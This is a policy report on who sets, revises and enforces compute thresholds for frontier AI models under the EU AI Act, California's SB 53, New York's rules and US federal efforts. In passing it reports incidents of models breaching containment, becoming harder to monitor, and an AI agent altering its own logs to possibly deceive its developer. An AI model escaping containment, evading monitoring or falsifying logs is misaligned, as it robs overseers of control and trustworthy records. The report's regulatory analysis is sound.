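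The April review cites an estimate that monitoring built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough of those chips to come into use. On that timeline, work that began in January 2027 would produce a usable system between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Governments can insist on such features because chip-making is concentrated in a few firms, but the review estimates that this concentration could weaken by about 2032 on a pessimistic view or 2036 on an optimistic one.

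## Who sets the numbers, revises them and checks compliance

To keep a compute threshold useful, officials need engineers who can tell them how models are changing and the legal power to revise the threshold in response. The European Commission has both, but its threshold for systemic risk has stayed at 10^25 FLOP since the AI Act became law in 2024. In the United States, the bodies that know the most about models generally can't change the thresholds.

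### Why the European threshold is still 10^25 FLOP

Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission first consults experts named by the member states. After it adopts the act, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three. They can reject a new figure but can't amend it. If the Commission had adopted a threshold of 10^26 on 1 December 2026, the new figure could have taken effect around March 2027.

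The Act doesn't specify whether the 10^25 FLOP threshold should go up or down. The recital reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* gives two examples of changes that might justify an adjustment. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, while more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it, because it makes 10^25 FLOP cheaper.

Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported revising it and giving companies a way to rebut the classification. The Act already has a rebuttal procedure, so these experts presumably wanted an easier one. The Commission planned to brief national governments in September 2025.

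In February 2026 an internal Commission note listed the review among that year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But by April the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026).

Legislators could have changed the threshold themselves in the Digital Omnibus, the package that delayed the high-risk rules. The Commission had preferred to keep the threshold out of its wider simplification reforms. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that the rules for general-purpose models continued as planned. In November, ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* still gave the threshold as 10^25 FLOP. The Commission does not appear to have adopted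 a delegated act by December.

Bertuzzi describes the decision as a test of how the Act can keep up with the market without becoming unpredictable. If a company plans an eight-month project around a threshold of 10^25 and the Commission lowers it to 3 × 10^24 in month five, the company may have to evaluate and secure a model it had budgeted for as an ordinary one. Raising the threshold causes less disruption, but it penalises companies that have already paid to comply, since their competitors no longer have to.

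A threshold of 10^26 would remove the presumption of systemic risk from Llama 3.1 405B and the Lyon company's model. If another model between the current threshold and 10^26 proved dangerous, the Commission would have to designate it individually. Yet the same internal note listed work on the criteria for systemic risk as something to de-prioritise. Raising the threshold without clarifying those criteria would make designation more important while leaving companies unsure how it works.

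Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act lets the Commission change thresholds, benchmarks and indicators by delegated act, but it doesn't let the Commission add a new tier of duties. Keeping brief notifications at 10^25 FLOP and starting the heavier duties at 10^26 would therefore require an amendment to the Act.

### The scientists who advise the Commission

The Commission has had technical advice on the threshold since before the rules applied. Between September 2024 and June 2025, its in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, commissioned six reports from outside experts on how to classify models. This work informed the Commission's guidelines on who has to comply.

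Erben and colleagues wrote the report on compute, *Training Compute Thresholds*, which covers both ways of counting compute and the difficulty of verifying training runs, including undeclared ones. It has the same main title as Heim and Koessler's 2024 paper, and Heim worked on both. Jaime Sevilla, another co-author of the report, directs Epoch AI. The Commission therefore got its advice on compute partly from a leading advocate of compute thresholds and the head of the organisation that produces the best-known estimates. They were sensible choices, but their involvement also shows how few experts the Commission can ask.

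A second report suggests a way to measure capability directly. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, start with a varied set of existing benchmarks. They then use principal components analysis, a statistical method that finds which combinations of scores account for most of the differences between models. In its simplest form, the result is a weighted sum:

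capability = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₖzₖ

Each z is a model's score on one benchmark, adjusted so that all the benchmarks have the same average and spread, and each w is that benchmark's weight. Officials could compare a model's total with those of the most advanced models, which is the comparison the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities requires. The Lyon company could use the same calculation to argue that its model is well behind.

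The weights depend on how scores vary together, though, not on how dangerous each skill is. If most models that do well in mathematics also do well in programming, both tests will get substantial weights. A virology test whose results don't follow that pattern will get a small weight, so a model with exceptional knowledge of viruses and average ability elsewhere would look average. An official using this index would still need separate tests for specific dangers.

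The centre also published a study of a model's reach, meaning how many people use it. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* describes reach as a possible key indicator of whether a model can affect society on a large scale. A moderately capable model that gives bad medical advice to 50 million people could be identified by its reach, though only after its release.

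The scientific panel now advises the Commission on an ongoing basis. Its members, appointed in June 2026, serve in a personal capacity. They can send alerts about particular models and advise on how to classify models with systemic risk. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* lists the subjects members discussed on 23 November: evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. The list doesn't include the compute threshold, but the Commission invited members to propose topics for later work.

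Two other advisory bodies, the Advisory Forum (which represents companies and civil society) and the AI Board (which represents member states), met the week before. The AI Office or the Commission updated each on technological developments, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Uuk's summaries don't mention the threshold either. The AI Board won't meet again until about March 2027.

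The Commission has had a detailed expert study of the figure since 2025 and has the legal power to act, so its delay looks like reluctance to choose between relieving European companies and keeping more models under supervision. Scientists can estimate how many models each threshold would cover, but the Commission has to make that choice.

### The AI Office's first months of enforcement

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, which is 600 million euros for a company with a turnover of 20 billion euros. California's maximum fine is 1 million dollars per violation. The Commission can also order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the market.

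The first step is usually a request for information. The AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's account gives 29 August, but Mätzler's date is probably more reliable because his firm represents providers of general-purpose models. All recipients had to answer questions about their basic duties, and providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about the duties that apply only to them.

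More than 30 companies had replied by October, including Chinese ones, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The Commission hasn't named them, and a request doesn't imply that a company has broken the law. Officials also have to check when each company released its models. If a model was on the European market before August 2025, its provider has until August 2027 to bring it into compliance, so a company may owe full documentation for a new model but not yet for an old one.

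A second set of requests, to OpenAI and Anthropic, is the clearest example so far of scientists and officials working together. After a special meeting on 9 October, the scientific panel contributed questions about recent incidents in which the companies' models had got out of control. The AI Office asked the companies to list every case in which a model had breached containment, and to say whether each case had affected the EU and what they had changed since. Uuk adds that the Commission asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The panel's members know which technical details to ask for, but only the Commission can fine a company for an incomplete or misleading answer.

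The office is small for this job. Stan counts 36 people in the unit responsible for evaluation. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the New York Times put the AI safety unit, probably the same one, at about 40 people in late September. With more than 30 companies to review, that leaves roughly one person per company to do the reviews, test models and consider requests for exemption. In February 2025, LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) already described the Commission as under-resourced.

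The Omnibus has since made the AI Office solely responsible for supervising certain applications built on general-purpose models, and AI within the largest online platforms and search engines. The Office can inspect companies, accept binding commitments and impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover, or about 2.7 million euros a day for a company with annual turnover of 20 billion euros. Its officials still have to review the documents before using these powers.

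To get more technical help, the office has hired a consortium led by Capgemini, an IT services company, with the consulting firm Wavestone and the French national testing laboratory, LNE. The consortium will model cyber threats, develop tests and assess models on request. This is quicker than recruiting dozens of civil servants who know how to find software flaws. But Capgemini also installs AI for clients, so the Commission should make sure the firm doesn't assess a developer it works with commercially.

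The law may not fully cover models before release. The New York Times called the July attack on Hugging Face a murky area for enforcement, because the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. Her position also has some basis, since the guidelines apply the systemic-risk duties once training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. OpenAI would have a weaker claim to the exemption for any model involved in the attack that was already on sale in Europe.

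Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from Commission President Ursula von der Leyen's party, complained that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. The Commission had then held its enforcement powers for less than two months, so the lack of any fine doesn't show much. Its failure to develop an independent check on compute is a better reason for concern. In November the campaign groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain wrote to EU leaders, pointing out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers report about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' compute figures and test results.

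In its next requests, the AI Office could start by asking each provider near the threshold for the figures behind both methods of counting compute. The main difficulty is having enough engineers to compare the figures while 36 people handle everything else.

### California, New York and CAISI

Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must review the state's thresholds every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It must consult academics, industry and open-source developers, and consider how early a company can know it is covered, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify it.

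Compute is the better measure on timing, and revenue is better on verification. The statute doesn't rank these criteria, so the department could defend either keeping the present definitions or replacing them. According to the Carnegie report on SB 53 that Ziosi co-wrote, the choice of which companies to cover will shape California's approach for years.

California's department can only recommend changes to the threshold. If it proposes a new threshold in January 2027 and the legislature passes an ordinary bill that year, the change will normally take effect in January 2028. The European Commission could change its own threshold in a few months. But California's department must publicly give its view every year, even if it recommends no change, and the Commission has no such deadline. It would be useful for the AI Act to require the Commission to publish a yearly decision on the 10^25 figure,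 with reasons.

New York has concentrated on supervision. DIGIT, the office that runs its registration scheme, can draw on the new evaluation centre at Binghamton University, which has 55 million dollars in donations and capital, according to The Paypers. This could let a small office use university researchers without hiring them all. For example, if OpenAI's framework promised a test for loss of control, DIGIT could ask Binghamton whether the test was sound.

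It is less clear what happens if a company won't cooperate. New York can take action against a company that fails to register, but a spokesperson declined to explain how. An evaluation centre also needs access to models. If it can use only the versions available to customers, it won't see unreleased models or those a company keeps for internal use.

| Institution | Power over the threshold | Source of technical expertise | Means of checking companies |
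|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission and its AI Office | Can amend it by delegated act, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Own staff, Joint Research Centre, scientific panel, contractors | Requests for documents, model evaluations, fines |
| California Department of Technology | Recommends changes every year | Consultation with academics, industry and others | None; other state bodies receive reports and enforce |
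| New York's DIGIT | Applies the figure in the statute | Binghamton centre | Registration and review of frameworks; the state can seek penalties |
| CAISI | None over the state or EU figures | Its own testers and the rest of NIST | Tests of public models, and of others if companies cooperate |

CAISI is almost the reverse of California's department. It has staff who test leading models, including DeepSeek's, but no authority to decide which developers a law covers. Maldonado's proposal would give CAISI that authority by having it write the definition. The agency would then need enough independence to resist pressure from both the companies it tests and an administration that wanted a particular company included or left out.

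### The federal contest

Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) explains that the United States still has no comprehensive federal AI law, although President Trump has tried to limit state AI laws by executive order. In June 2026 he signed Executive Order 14409, which required federal agencies to create a classified benchmark within 60 days. A model that meets the benchmark becomes a "covered frontier model", and its developer can join a voluntary scheme that gives the government access to the model for up to 30 days before wider release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but the administration shortened the period after industry objected.

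Keeping the benchmark secret makes it harder for a developer to train a model to score just below the limit. But a developer may then not know whether its model is covered, which is the uncertainty that compute thresholds were meant to remove. That matters less while the scheme is voluntary. If Congress made it compulsory, companies would need at least a way to ask for a ruling before they planned a release.

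Ten days after the order, the government restricted two models without using any published threshold. It directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its latest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, over concerns that users could get past their safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so on 12 June it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans. An engineer could have explained beforehand that this would happen. More than 100 approved American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, and four days later the government lifted the restrictions, except on Mythos for organisations outside the United States.

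Bills in Congress would set the number more openly. The Great American AI Act, the House draft that Maldonado criticises, would put the states' threshold of 10^26 operations into federal law. Anthropic's draft reportedly starts at 10^25. If Congress writes a figure into a statute, developers can rely on it, but only Congress can change it. Congress could instead set a starting figure and let CAISI revise it within limits, for example by no more than a factor of ten without a new vote in Congress. After *Loper Bright*, the bill would have to grant that power explicitly.

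Congress also has to decide whether federal law should override, or pre-empt, state law. A broad clause could leave DIGIT in place with no state duties to enforce and make California's annual review pointless. A narrower clause could set a single federal definition of a frontier model, so that companies count compute only once, while still letting states require faster incident reports or outside audits. A federal definition could enter California law even without pre-emption, because SB 53 directs the state's department to align its definitions with federal ones where this fits the law's purposes.

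The November elections changed who will negotiate this. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. The new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. Bills that haven't passed by then will lapse, and their supporters will have to reintroduce them.

Democrats will control which bills reach a vote, but Trump can veto them, and most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate. A bill that overrides state laws and puts little in their place now looks unlikely to pass. A bill that imposes strict duties and leaves state laws in place also looks unlikely to pass, since the president would probably reject it. A deal would have to offer companies a single national rule and Democrats enforcement at least as strong as the states'. Even if both parties want a deal, they are very unlikely to reach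 it before New York's and Illinois's laws take effect on 1 January.

### Experts who move between companies, institutes and government

The Carnegie report on SB 53 lists 18 contributors and notes a new employer for six of them. Michael Chen went from the University of Oxford to California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports that SB 53 requires. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar went from Carnegie to Anthropic. Dean Ball, who advised on the report, joined OpenAI, one of the companies he and Ramakrishnan designed their proposed spending trigger to cover. Two others moved to Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, and Ziosi moved to the Ada Lovelace Institute.

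Governments gain a great deal from this movement of staff. An emergency services office with expertise in wildfires and earthquakes now has to decide whether an AI agent that altered its own logs deceived its developer. Someone who has spent a year studying such incidents can recognise which details are missing from a company's report. Similarly, an official who has worked on large training runs will know that 11% utilisation is suspiciously low for one, which a lawyer might not. Governments rarely match AI companies' salaries, so they may only be able to keep such people for a few years.

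Companies also benefit from hiring former policy researchers. They gain influence, and the researchers can tell engineers what a vague clause was meant to achieve and persuade them to keep the records regulators will want.

The danger is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises. This can happen without bribery. An official who hopes to work for a company soon may ask it easier questions when reviewing its safety framework. Officials who trained at the same few laboratories may share assumptions common there, such as that a review should start with the company's own tests. A former official also knows how the agency chooses its cases, which gives a new employer an advantage over start-ups that can't afford to hire former officials.

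The Carnegie notes don't show that any of this happened. According to them, most of those who moved had finished their work first, and the report recommends stronger outside evaluation, which doesn't obviously favour AI companies. But people often discuss a new job for months before taking it, so a completion date is weak evidence of independence. The notes would be more informative if they gave the date when each person began talks with a new employer.

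*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026) had stricter rules for industry experts. The few who took part could comment on drafts, but they had no vote or veto, and the other contributors were free to ignore their comments. Regulators can also deny companies a vote, but they can't ignore them as easily, because companies hold most of the data on how models work.

Conflicts of interest can also arise when one office both promotes an industry and regulates it. In April 2026 the AI Office convened more than 100 experts to advise on making Europe more competitive in frontier AI. Nine European developers, including Mistral, took part, as did large developers from outside Europe. Agenda Digitale's *Frontier AI in UE, la strada per la sovranità* (2026) points out that the same office enforces the rules. Officials who asked Mistral how to help it grow may later have to recommend fining it.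 Giving the two jobs to separate teams would help, but a unit of 36 people can't be divided very far.

Waiting periods before officials can join companies, like those for auditors, would address the most obvious conflicts of interest but discourage some engineers from becoming officials. A wait of six months or a year, limited to companies whose files the official handled, seems a reasonable compromise. As with technical standards, industry engineers can safely help decide how to count operations, but people who don't stand to gain from the result should set the threshold.
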